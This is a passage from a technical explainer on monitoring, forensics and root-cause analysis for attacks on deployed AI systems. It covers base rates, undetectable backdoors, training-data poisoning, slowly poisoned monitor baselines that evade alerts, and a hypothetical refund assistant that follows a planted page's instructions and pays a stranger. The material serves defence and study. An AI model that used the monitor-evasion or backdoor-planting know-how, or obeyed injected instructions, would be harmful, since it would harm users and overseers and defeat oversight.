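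Other records can separate the causes, and Bayes' rule shows how much each record changes the probability of an attack. Suppose launches, drift and faults together cause 20 shift alerts for every one that an attack causes, so an alert alone has a 5% chance of indicating an attack. The operator finds nothing in the release calendar for that day. If that is true of 90% of attacks and 20% of harmless shifts, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of 4.5 and the probability reaches 18%. The operator then finds that three new accounts sent most of the unusual queries. If that happens in 60% of attacks and 3% of harmless shifts, the odds rise by another factor of 20 and the probability reaches 82%.

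The figures are invented, and the multiplication again assumes independent evidence, but the example shows why a common shortcut is unreliable. The lack of a known harmless explanation isn't yet good evidence of an attack, because unrecorded changes are common. A launch on the calendar doesn't rule out an attack either, since an attacker can be active on launch day.

### How common real attacks are

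The base rate is the number in Bayes' rule that operators know least about. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes, but only five of them described attacks on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary security incidents such as hidden cryptocurrency mining, and nine gave descriptions too vague to classify.

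Even the five cases are doubtful. Three described evasion, but two of those concerned recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the practitioners themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. One of the two poisoning cases was a vague remark about retrained systems giving false outputs. In the other, employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Elsewhere in the survey, a practitioner described apparent poisoning, in which one very common family of malware had distorted a model's training, but the cause was a badly configured filter.

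These numbers can't be used directly in Bayes' rule. They are shares of practitioners, not of requests, and Grosse and colleagues recruited many participants through their own contacts and online communities. Practitioners could also report only the attacks they had noticed, so a company that doesn't monitor its models may report none even if it was attacked.

Much research on evasion assumes an attacker who uses gradients, calculations of how a small change to each part of an input would alter the model's output. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from inputs crafted this way. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company's working phishing-website detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for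 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority of the phishing pages that the researchers examined were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, they found simple tricks that have been known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that most of this detector's failures came from "natural" changes that its developers couldn't have predicted. The pages were built to steal from visitors, but most showed no sign of having been designed to fool the model. An alert can therefore correctly flag a malicious page without being evidence of an attack on the classifier. However, the sample contains only pages on which the detector was unsure, so it would miss any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

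Newer sources mostly add opinions rather than counts of attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with systems that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese's work to say that there is no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients. It adds that outsiders can't read a deployed detector's gradients and that nobody designs these systems to answer outsiders' queries. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), by contrast, cites earlier work claiming that attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. Both could be right, because attackers may seldom use the methods that researchers study and often use simpler ones that nobody records as attacks on a model.

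*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that industry's concern may be limited because companies give outsiders little access to their models, which keeps the attack surface small. That reasoning fits a factory's internal inspection model much better than a public chatbot. The 2022 survey also didn't ask about prompt injection, which requires only text, not gradients or access to training.

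Operators are better off using a range of base rates than a single guess. If the service above receives 10 malicious requests a day instead of 100, only 0.1% of the monitor's alerts are real. If it receives 1,000, 8.7% are real. Among alerts confirmed by an independent second check, the figures rise to 8% and 90%, which could justify different responses to the same alert.

### What silence is worth

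The monitor raises no alert on almost 10 million requests a day, and five of those are attacks that get through. That is one in two million, compared with one in 100,000 among all requests. The absence of an alert therefore reduces an already small risk by a factor of 20.

The factor of 20 depends on the 95% detection rate, which comes from test attacks, and real attackers may use different ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, built a scanner that found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence. If one downloaded model in 100 has this kind of backdoor and the scanner never flags a clean model, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. If attackers switch to a kind that the scanner finds only one time in ten, a clean scan lowers the chance only to 0.9%.

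Checking requests that raised no alert by hand can't rule out attacks either, because a sample can easily miss rare ones. If an analyst examines 3,000 requests chosen at random and finds no attack, the analyst can be 95% confident only that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of traffic, which on this service could still mean up to about 10,000 attacks a day.

Test results would give more reason to trust a detector's silence if the detector could be shown to work against every attack of a given kind. Two theoretical results, one on altered inputs and one on backdoors, show how difficult that would be.

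### A limit on detecting altered inputs

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, even though detection sounds easier. His detector is a classifier that can also reject an image without working out what it originally showed. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε of the original, either gives the correct label or rejects. Anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

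The construction is short. Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2.

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search every possible image within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives there.

The search must succeed because the detector accepts the original image, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered one, so it is within ε of the original. Within that distance, the detector never accepts an image that the classifier mislabels, so the classifier's label is correct. By the same argument, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

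Tramèr's construction can be used to check claims about detectors. Raghuram and colleagues reported a detector in 2021 that, on a standard set of small photographs, missed at most 19% of altered images and falsely flagged at most 20% of clean ones. Its ordinary classification error was 5%. Even if those failures never overlap, the detector is robust on at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56% of images, for changes of up to 4.0 on the paper's scale. The construction would turn it into a classifier that is robust on the same 56% for changes of up to 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was robust on 10%. He examined 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed.

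It is more likely that the dozen teams used test attacks that were too weak than that they made a breakthrough in classification and didn't report it. Most tested only against fixed attacks, although Raghuram and colleagues tried to adapt theirs to the detector. Attackers who know how a detector works have defeated many published detectors.

The theorem doesn't show that detection is impossible. The proof relies on a search through every nearby image, which would take far too much computation, so an efficient detector could exist even if no efficient classifier did. Tramèr doubts that this gap offers much hope, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. This judgement is about current methods and isn't part of the proof.

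The proof also needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality: the distance between two inputs can't exceed the total distance when going through a third. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't satisfy this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the altered road signs described earlier. It is also unclear what distance would suit a reworded prompt, which can share few words with the original and mean the same thing.

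Being able to reject inputs does help. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be made into a detector robust at ε, though again with impractical amounts of computation. Systems with mathematical guarantees fit this pattern. One certified classifier was robust on 39% of images at a given distance, and a separately designed detector was robust on 37% at twice that distance. An operator who can tolerate rejecting some inputs can hope to resist changes about twice as large, at a similar success rate.

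### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The result for backdoors is worse for defenders but applies to a narrower situation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making a slight change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount. The company could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

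Goldwasser and colleagues give two ways to build a backdoor. One works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A bank that can only send queries has no practical way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, because it would have to forge a signature. Seeing some applications that trigger the backdoor wouldn't help the bank or anyone else make new ones.

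This protects the backdoor from a bank that sends queries, but not from one that reads the model's parameters. For certain simple models, the other kind of construction protects it even from a bank that reads the parameters. The training program for these models draws one set of numbers at random, leaves them fixed, and fits the rest of the model around them. The dishonest company uses the agreed training program and data and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing them so that they contain a hidden pattern but look random. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the full model and the training data.

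The proofs depend on the following premises:

- The attacker carries out the training, and so controls more than the data.
- Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.
- The bank has a realistic amount of computing time.
- For the protection against a bank that reads the parameters, the model belongs to one of the simple families in the proof. These don't include today's large language models.

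The theorem also covers only attempts to find the backdoor by examining the model, so the bank could still notice later that certain approved borrowers never repay. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could also take a precaution during training by supplying the random numbers itself and requiring proof that the company ran the agreed program. That suits a company hired only for its computers, but is much harder to arrange when the company also provides the expertise.

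An outsider who plants bad records in somebody else's training data has less control. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result about the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. Defenders need to know this rule when it covers many possible triggers, because they could never finish blocking them one by one.

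Kaneko's argument applies when the rule influences training only through the labels on poisoned examples. Training then learns the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the procedure and learn it too. An attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when recovering the secret was a hard cryptographic problem.

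But this result gives little reason to believe a model has no backdoor just because a scanner raises no alert. The defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of inputs already labeled as triggering or harmless. Before an incident, an operator probably has no triggering examples. Kaneko also separates reconstructing the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction. The result is more useful after an attack, when investigators may have collected enough triggered inputs to learn from.

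### Poisoning the baseline

An attacker can also cause silence by changing what the monitor treats as normal. The lender's query counts had an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose one in ten of the windows counted that month belonged to an attacker who sent 400 queries in each. The average would rise to 76 and the standard deviation to about 109. The attacker's windows would then score (400 − 76) / 109, or about 3.0, which is below the threshold of 4, so they would raise no alert.

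The median and the median absolute deviation, which Neural Cleanse uses to find outliers, give much better protection here. If ordinary traffic follows a bell curve, the median rises only from 40 to about 42, and a window of 400 queries scores about 21. This works while attack traffic is a small minority of the reference data, but fails when the attacker supplies most of it, as might happen with a new account that the monitor compares only with its own past.

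A baseline that updates itself has a different weakness: it can miss a gradual increase. Suppose the lender compares each account with its own average from the previous week and keeps the standard deviation at 15. An account that starts at an average of 40 queries per ten-minute window and adds 50 each week scores 50 / 15, or 3.3, every time. After 23 weeks it is sending 1,190 queries per window without raising an alert. If the lender had kept the original average of 40 as the baseline, the account would have scored 6.7 in the second week.

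Freezing the baseline would catch this growth, but it would also flag every honest customer whose business grows. The operator can keep a recent baseline to catch sudden changes and an old one to catch slow changes, and have someone investigate accounts that are normal by the recent baseline but not by the old one. Waiting a few weeks before adding new data to the baseline also helps, because the operator can leave out data from any attack discovered in the meantime. These measures only give the operator a reason to investigate, since neither can distinguish slow poisoning from slow drift.

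### Raising the attacker's cost and keeping evidence

Detection can be useful without being perfect. Evtimov and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security. No system is completely secure, so the defender should make an attack take more effort than it is worth. When they attacked their own organisation's systems, they seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model's parameters. They therefore recommend that a system stop answering a client after several suspicious inputs.

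A rough calculation shows how much such a lockout might achieve. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the monitor flags 30% of failed attempts, and the system closes an account after three flags. Without the lockout, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. With it, the attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding before the account closes, and so needs five or six accounts on average. Much of the lockout's value therefore depends on how hard it is to get an account, which is independent of the detector. Needing several accounts is a small nuisance if anyone can open one with a throwaway email address, but it may be enough to end the attack if each account requires a verified company and a signed contract.

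The lockout doesn't make the attack harder when the attacker prepares the input on a substitute model and sends only the finished version. It also does harm when an innocent customer keeps triggering the monitor, as in the example of the oddly formatted requests.

Apruzzese and colleagues provide some field evidence for the general idea in their description of Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers are meant to block bulk attacks, such as those that need many queries, and few events reach the final deep-learning layer. Because the result is delayed and reflects several layers, a spammer may not learn which change made the difference. This evidence describes the design but doesn't measure how much it hinders spammers.

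An attacker's effort is difficult to measure. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A defence that counts queries would have hindered the faster team more, although the slower one had probably spent more time on the problem. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that time matters more than queries, and that defences which stop only attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable because such attackers are more common. That argument is reasonable for a spam filter, where most attackers look for easy targets, but weaker for a model that one determined attacker has a strong reason to defeat.

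The base-rate problem matters less when alerts are used to decide which evidence to keep. In the service with 10 million requests a day, more than 99% of alerts are false, so a single alert doesn't justify accusing a customer. But the operator could save the full record of every flagged request, which is about 0.1% of the traffic and includes 95 of the 100 attacks. Saving a record because of a false alert only uses some storage, whereas a false accusation could lose the operator a customer.

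The 95 are again attacks like the ones in the tests. Attacks designed to avoid the monitor are among the unflagged requests, for which this rule saves no records. If a complaint reveals one of them weeks later, the operator can trace it only if every request was logged, flagged or not, even if only with its account, time and model version.

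## Finding the root cause of a flagged behaviour

Suppose a monitor flags a rare tool call by the shop's refund assistant, and the record shows that the assistant paid a £400 refund into a stranger's bank account. An analyst finds that somebody planted a page in the shop's document store with instructions for the assistant to use that account. The payment went through because the payment tool accepts any account number. The alert was correct, but the shop still has to decide what to fix.

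### What counts as a root cause

A factor is a root cause of a behaviour if the behaviour would not have happened without it and repairing the factor prevents the behaviour from returning. The first condition is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different.

People also use "cause" for the trigger, the event that set the behaviour off, which here was a customer's request for a refund. There would have been no payment without the request, but it was legitimate, so the shop has nothing to repair there. A weakness is a property that an attacker can exploit, such as the model's tendency to follow instructions in a fetched page. It can exist for years without causing an incident, so finding a weakness doesn't prove that it caused this incident. The person responsible might be the contractor who planted the page, or the manager who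 approved a payment tool with no limits. Responsibility depends on contracts and laws as well as causes, and experiments on the model can't settle it.

The planted page and the unrestricted tool were both necessary. Without the page, the money would have gone to the customer. If the tool could have paid only the card used for the purchase, the assistant would have tried to pay the stranger and failed. To apply the second half of the definition, the shop has to specify which behaviour must not return. Deleting the page stops this payment from recurring until somebody plants another. Restricting the tool stops payments to strangers whatever the assistant reads, but a planted page could still make the assistant give customers a false returns address. The shop therefore has two root causes to repair. It could trace the causes further back, for example to whoever gave the contractor write access,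 but a sensible place to stop is at the factors that the operator or its suppliers can change.

The investigator needs to adjust the test when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the behaviour. If the attacker planted the same instruction on two pages, deleting one page leaves the payment unchanged, so testing each page separately would wrongly rule out both. The investigator has to delete both pages together.

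### What each investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a four-phase process for investigating AI systems after an incident: collecting evidence, preserving it, analysing it and reporting the findings. They argue that what an investigator can do in each phase depends mainly on their access to the system.

An investigator with white-box access, typically the model's owner, can see the model's parameters, its training data and the records of how it was trained. An investigator with grey-box access, typically a company that deploys somebody else's model, can see the system around the model, including logs, prompts, the retrieval store and tool-call traces. An investigator with black-box access, such as an outside regulator, sees only inputs, outputs and timing. Investigators often have a mixture, such as logs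 without the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also adapt a rule from ordinary computer forensics, which is to collect first whatever will disappear first. Their order of volatility has nine levels.

| Level | Evidence | Can an investigator recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, including activations | Rarely, and only with instruments already in place |
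| 2 | The context window: everything the model received | Only if the serving software logged it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if somebody was capturing it at the time |
| 4 | Memory of the host computer and the agent software | In principle, but tools for reading it are immature |
| 5 | Serving logs | Usually, if logging was on |
| 6 | The retrieval store | Yes, but its contents keep changing |
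| 7 | Saved tool-call traces and the agent's memory | Where the software records them |
| 8 | Model checkpoints and parameters | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and its history | Usually only by the original developer |

The order is a sensible default, but local conditions can change it. For example, a shop that edits its help pages every hour and keeps its logs for 90 days should copy the pages before the logs.

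The organisation first harmed by an incident often cannot get the evidence that best explains it. The training data and parameters survive for a long time, but they usually stay with the provider. This problem is worst for data poisoning and backdoors. The most volatile evidence is easier for the organisation to obtain, but it is lost unless someone arranged beforehand to record it. For prompt injection, the most useful evidence is the context window, which a deployer can save itself.

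Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their process with a hypothetical financial firm. Its assistant, built on an outside provider's model, steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm finds that a suspicious entry in its retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the policy checks on transactions ran as configured. The provider links the behaviour to poisoned examples used in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A regulator can show that the assistant behaves harmfully but not why, and by then the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the provider's finding as high confidence, the firm's as medium and the regulator's as low.

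The firm's investigation isn't finished by the counterfactual test. If the checks ran as configured and still let an unauthorised transaction through, their configuration may be a second root cause. The confidence ratings also depend too heavily on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that methods for linking behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce.

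The process is a proposal that has not yet been tested on a collection of real investigations. It also needs a tool the field lacks, called model version attestation. This is a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version, configuration and retrieval state produced a given output. Without such a record, a regulator who tests a model in October can't be sure it is the same one that caused harm in August.

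### Replaying the behaviour

To find out which factor caused the flagged behaviour, the investigator has to run the system again. Somebody must save the context first, before any repairs. An engineer who deletes a planted page without keeping a copy can no longer test what it did.

For the refund assistant, the record should include the customer's message before and after preprocessing, the system prompt, the pages the assistant fetched, every tool call with its result, and anything stored in its memory about the account. It should also include the model version, the sampling settings that control how random the output is, and the server that handled the request. The investigator then replays the request in a copy of the system where the payment tool returns its recorded reply without moving any money.

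The first replays should change nothing, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same input may not produce the same behaviour each time. Suppose the assistant pays the stranger in 20% of unchanged replays. The investigator removes the planted page, replays the request once and sees a correct refund. That is almost worthless as evidence, since four out of five replays would have gone well even with the page present. If the behaviour has a probability p in each replay, the probability of seeing none in n independent replays is:

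(1 − p)ⁿ

If a bad payment occurs in 20% of replays, the chance of seeing none in 14 replays is 4.4%. To bring that chance below 5%, the investigator needs 59 clean replays if bad payments occur in 5% of replays, and 299 if they occur in 1%.

Testing several factors requires more replays of each. If the investigator tests five factors with 14 replays each and none of the factors has any effect, there is still a 20% chance that at least one will seem to stop the behaviour. With 30 replays each, the chance falls to 0.6%.

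Failure to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence too. If twenty unchanged replays produce no bad payment, the rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Turning off the randomness doesn't solve the problem, because the model would then always output the most probable next token, and a behaviour that customers saw one time in five might never appear.

### Changing one factor at a time

Once the investigator knows how often the behaviour occurs, they change one factor, keep everything else as recorded and count again. Each cause that an attacker could introduce has a non-malicious counterpart.

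| Change | If the behaviour stops, possible attacks | Explanations without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Load the previous model version | Poisoned fine-tuning data; a backdoor; a swapped file | An ordinary update that made the model worse |
| Restore the last reviewed system prompt | Tampering through a stolen login | A colleague's careless edit |
| Remove fetched pages, singly and together | Retrieval poisoning; indirect prompt injection | An outdated or badly worded page |
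| Replace tool results with known good ones | An injection in an email or web page that a tool returned | A faulty tool or wrong data |
| Send the request from a new account and another client | Planted text in the account's memory; a tampered app | A client bug; a faulty server handling that account's traffic |

The investigator should also test tool permissions. If a restricted payment tool blocks the transfer but the assistant keeps attempting it, the permission was necessary for the loss but not for the attempt. An investigator who counts only completed payments would miss the continuing attempts and might leave the planted page in place.

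Sometimes a change reduces the behaviour without stopping it. Suppose the assistant pays the stranger in 12 of 40 unchanged replays and in 4 of 40 replays without the planted page. The rate falls by 20 percentage points, but with so few replays the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 37 points. The page is probably one cause and there is probably another, perhaps a second copy of the instruction elsewhere in the store.

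Two changes may each stop the behaviour completely. For example, the behaviour might occur in 18 of 30 unchanged replays, but in none of 30 without the page and none of 30 with the previous model version. Both the page and the new version are therefore necessary for the behaviour. The page might contain the trigger for a backdoor in the new version, or the new version might be more likely to follow instructions in documents. Paraphrasing the page can help distinguish these cases. A backdoor that needs an exact phrase should stop working, while an ordinary injected instruction will probably still work. The result is less clear if a backdoor responds to a subject rather than a phrase.

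If the behaviour persists after every change in the table, the customer's wording may be the cause, as in a jailbreak. It's also possible that two factors are each enough to cause it, or that the cause is something the investigator hasn't varied.

There may have been no attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of causes includes a model that works as built and still does harm. This possibility deserves its own test instead of being assumed once the other causes are ruled out. The investigator can write new refund requests in plain language, use only reviewed pages and the reviewed prompt, and count how often the assistant pays the wrong account. If the rate is about the same as in the incident, there is little reason to suspect an attacker.

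The replays identify a factor inside the system but don't show who put it there or why. If the cause is a page, the investigator still has to find its author, and if it is a fine-tuned version, somebody has to find the training examples responsible. A deployer may also be unable to run some of the tests, for instance when the provider has withdrawn the previous version.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

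Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which users had been complaining since early August 2025 that Claude's answers were getting worse. The company eventually found that the cause was three separate faults in its serving infrastructure, not an attack.

The routing fault began on 5 August and at first sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, where they got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, but it took about two more weeks to reach every platform.

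The corruption fault came from a misconfiguration on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The compiler fault also began on 25 August, when new code for choosing tokens exposed an old bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable next token from the choice. Anthropic rolled the code back for Claude Haiku 3.5 after ten days and for Claude Opus 3 after 18. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there as a precaution.

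Most of the delay came before Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, because the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Even then, the company's tests didn't pick up the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change.

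The 0.8% rate alone would have made the routing fault hard to find. A tester sending independent requests would have needed 373 of them for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, compared with 18 in the worst hour. Routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. A tester who sent all 373 requests in one conversation could have reached a correct server every time, while a user first sent to a wrong server could have had bad answers all day. The replay calculation assumes independent requests, so replays should use fresh sessions and, where possible, different servers.

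The compiler fault was even harder to test. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. In August they believed they had repaired the root cause, so they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the deeper compiler bug. They had repaired one cause, by the definition above, but another remained, and the behaviour returned.

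Anthropic also declared a fault resolved before finding its full extent. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted a company notice that a fault affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 had been fixed. Three days later, an update to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the affected models.

This case complicates the link that Dehghantanha and Homayoun draw between access and confidence. Anthropic had the parameters, the code and the servers, but its engineers had trouble getting the affected conversations, which are much nearer the volatile end of the order. A customer who had saved a bad answer held evidence the company needed. The case also shows the limits of changing one factor at a time, because Sonnet 4 had both the routing fault and the corruption fault in late August, and repairing only one would have left some users with bad answers.

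### Automated attribution in agent systems

Naveed and colleagues found that people still do much of the work of investigating problems in deployed systems. The work grows quickly when several language-model agents share a task, because a single run can produce more than a hundred steps. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to read the log and find the step that went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard test, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 are short logs from automatically assembled teams of agents, and 58 are longer logs from a hand-built system. They define a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would turn the failure into a success, and if a run has several, they choose the earliest. Three experts labelled the agent and step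 responsible in each log. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the error by reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain it. Averaged over the test conditions, reading the whole log was best for finding the agent responsible, with 53.5% accuracy. Judging one step at a time was best for finding the exact step, with 14.2% accuracy, compared with an average of 11.6% for random guessing.

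Results have improved considerably since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has the model work backwards from the wrong answer through the information each step used. The model shortlists up to four candidates and judges whether correcting each would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with simple prompts. The GPT-4o rows below show its results without access to the task's correct answer.

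| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (Zhang and colleagues) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, tracing errors backwards (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
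| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

A simple prompt to a 2026 model does about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. But the comparison is rough, because the percentages for Opus 5 are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs. At that size, a single long log would change the score by 3.6 percentage points.

Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of small models as the models processed the logs. A probe on a model with 7 billion parameters found the right step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt on the same model. The researchers conclude that models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. Some of the gap may come from training, since only the probes were trained on labelled failures.

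*StepFinder* (2026) applies anomaly detection to diagnosis by giving each step in a log an anomaly score. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained it to compare it with their own method, which learns to rank a run's steps by their wording. On runs where researchers had deliberately inserted an error, *StepFinder* found the exact step 73.3% of the time and the ranking method 88.5%, averaged over the agent systems tested. On natural failures, the figures were 11% and 27%. An operator should therefore ask whether a tool's advertised accuracy was measured on inserted errors.

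Root causes are even harder to find in long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 natural failures with a median length of 145 steps. Its best method found the exact step in 24.1% of them and the responsible role in 51.1%, although always naming the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3%. Two human annotators labelling the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases.

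Part of the disagreement may come from differing definitions of a root cause. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Both mistakes were necessary for the failure, like the planted page and the unrestricted tool. Under Who&When's rule, the root cause is the invention, because it came first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the failed check, because the system could still have recovered until then. A tool can therefore be right under one rule and wrong under the other. A shop that wants to prevent a repeat would need to know about both mistakes.

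Low scores can also reflect poor records. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CatchBench* that a score alone doesn't show whether the record is thin or the method is weak. Chen and colleagues separated the two by keeping the method fixed and varying the record. With full traces from 220 failures, their tool found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Re-running the system from suspected steps raised the figure only from 30.3% to 33.3%. At least for their tool, saving the agents' inputs and the system description improved diagnosis much more than re-running the system.

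Replays are still important because most of this work never reruns the system with the suspected error corrected. The labels in Who&When are experts' judgements about what a correction would have changed, and the final check by Liao and colleagues is a language model's judgement. An investigator can use these tools to choose where to start replaying. When given the whole log, GPT-4o came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time on the long logs in Who&When.

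These tests also contain only ordinary mistakes, so they don't measure how well the tools diagnose attacks. In the refund case, a tool that has to identify an agent and a step might pick out the assistant and its payment, because the person who planted the page isn't an agent in the log. The log also contains the planted instruction, which could influence a language model that reads it during the investigation, so that model should have no access to payment tools or anything else an attacker could misuse through an injected instruction.

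## Tracing a bad output to poisoned training data

Replays may show that a bad behaviour began with a new model version. If the new version differs from the old one only in its training data, the investigator has to find the examples that caused the behaviour. This is a form of traceback, which means working back from one bad output to its cause. The methods below need the input, the bad output, the model and (with one exception) the full training set. A deployer usually has only the input and output, which it can save and send to the provider.

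### Why single examples look innocent

The street-sign classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carries a sticker. To find the cause, an investigator could remove some training images, retrain the model and check whether it still misreads the sign. Trying every subset is impractical, because even 40 images have about a trillion subsets, and for 50,000 images the number of subsets has more than 15,000 digits.

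Removing one image at a time would take only 50,000 retrainings, but it would miss the poisoned images. If the attacker planted 5,000 stickered images, a model trained on 4,999 of them would still learn that a sticker means a speed limit, so removing any one of them would not correct the output. The refund assistant had the same problem on a small scale when two planted pages carried the same instruction.

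An influence function is a shortcut that estimates the effect of leaving out one example without retraining. It measures the effect on the loss for the bad output:

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the wrong label)

A low loss means the model is confident in its mistake. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried influence functions on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, after poisoning a tenth of them. Precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million larger photographs, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

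### Clustering and unlearning

The tool that Shan and colleagues built tests groups of examples. For each group, it needs only a yes or no answer to whether the model makes the mistake just as confidently without it. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each example, calculate how the parameters in the model's last layer would move if training pushed the model to give every label the same probability. This list of movements is a gradient. Examples that taught the model similar things have similar gradients.
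2. Sort the examples into two clusters with similar gradients.
3. Unlearn one cluster by fine-tuning a copy of the model until it gives equal probabilities on that cluster while still labelling the rest as before. This approximates retraining without the cluster. (Here unlearning is only a test. Using it to repair a model is more demanding.)
4. Give the copy the input that went wrong. If the loss hasn't risen, discard the cluster as innocent. If it has, keep the cluster.
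5. Split whatever is left and repeat until no cluster can go.

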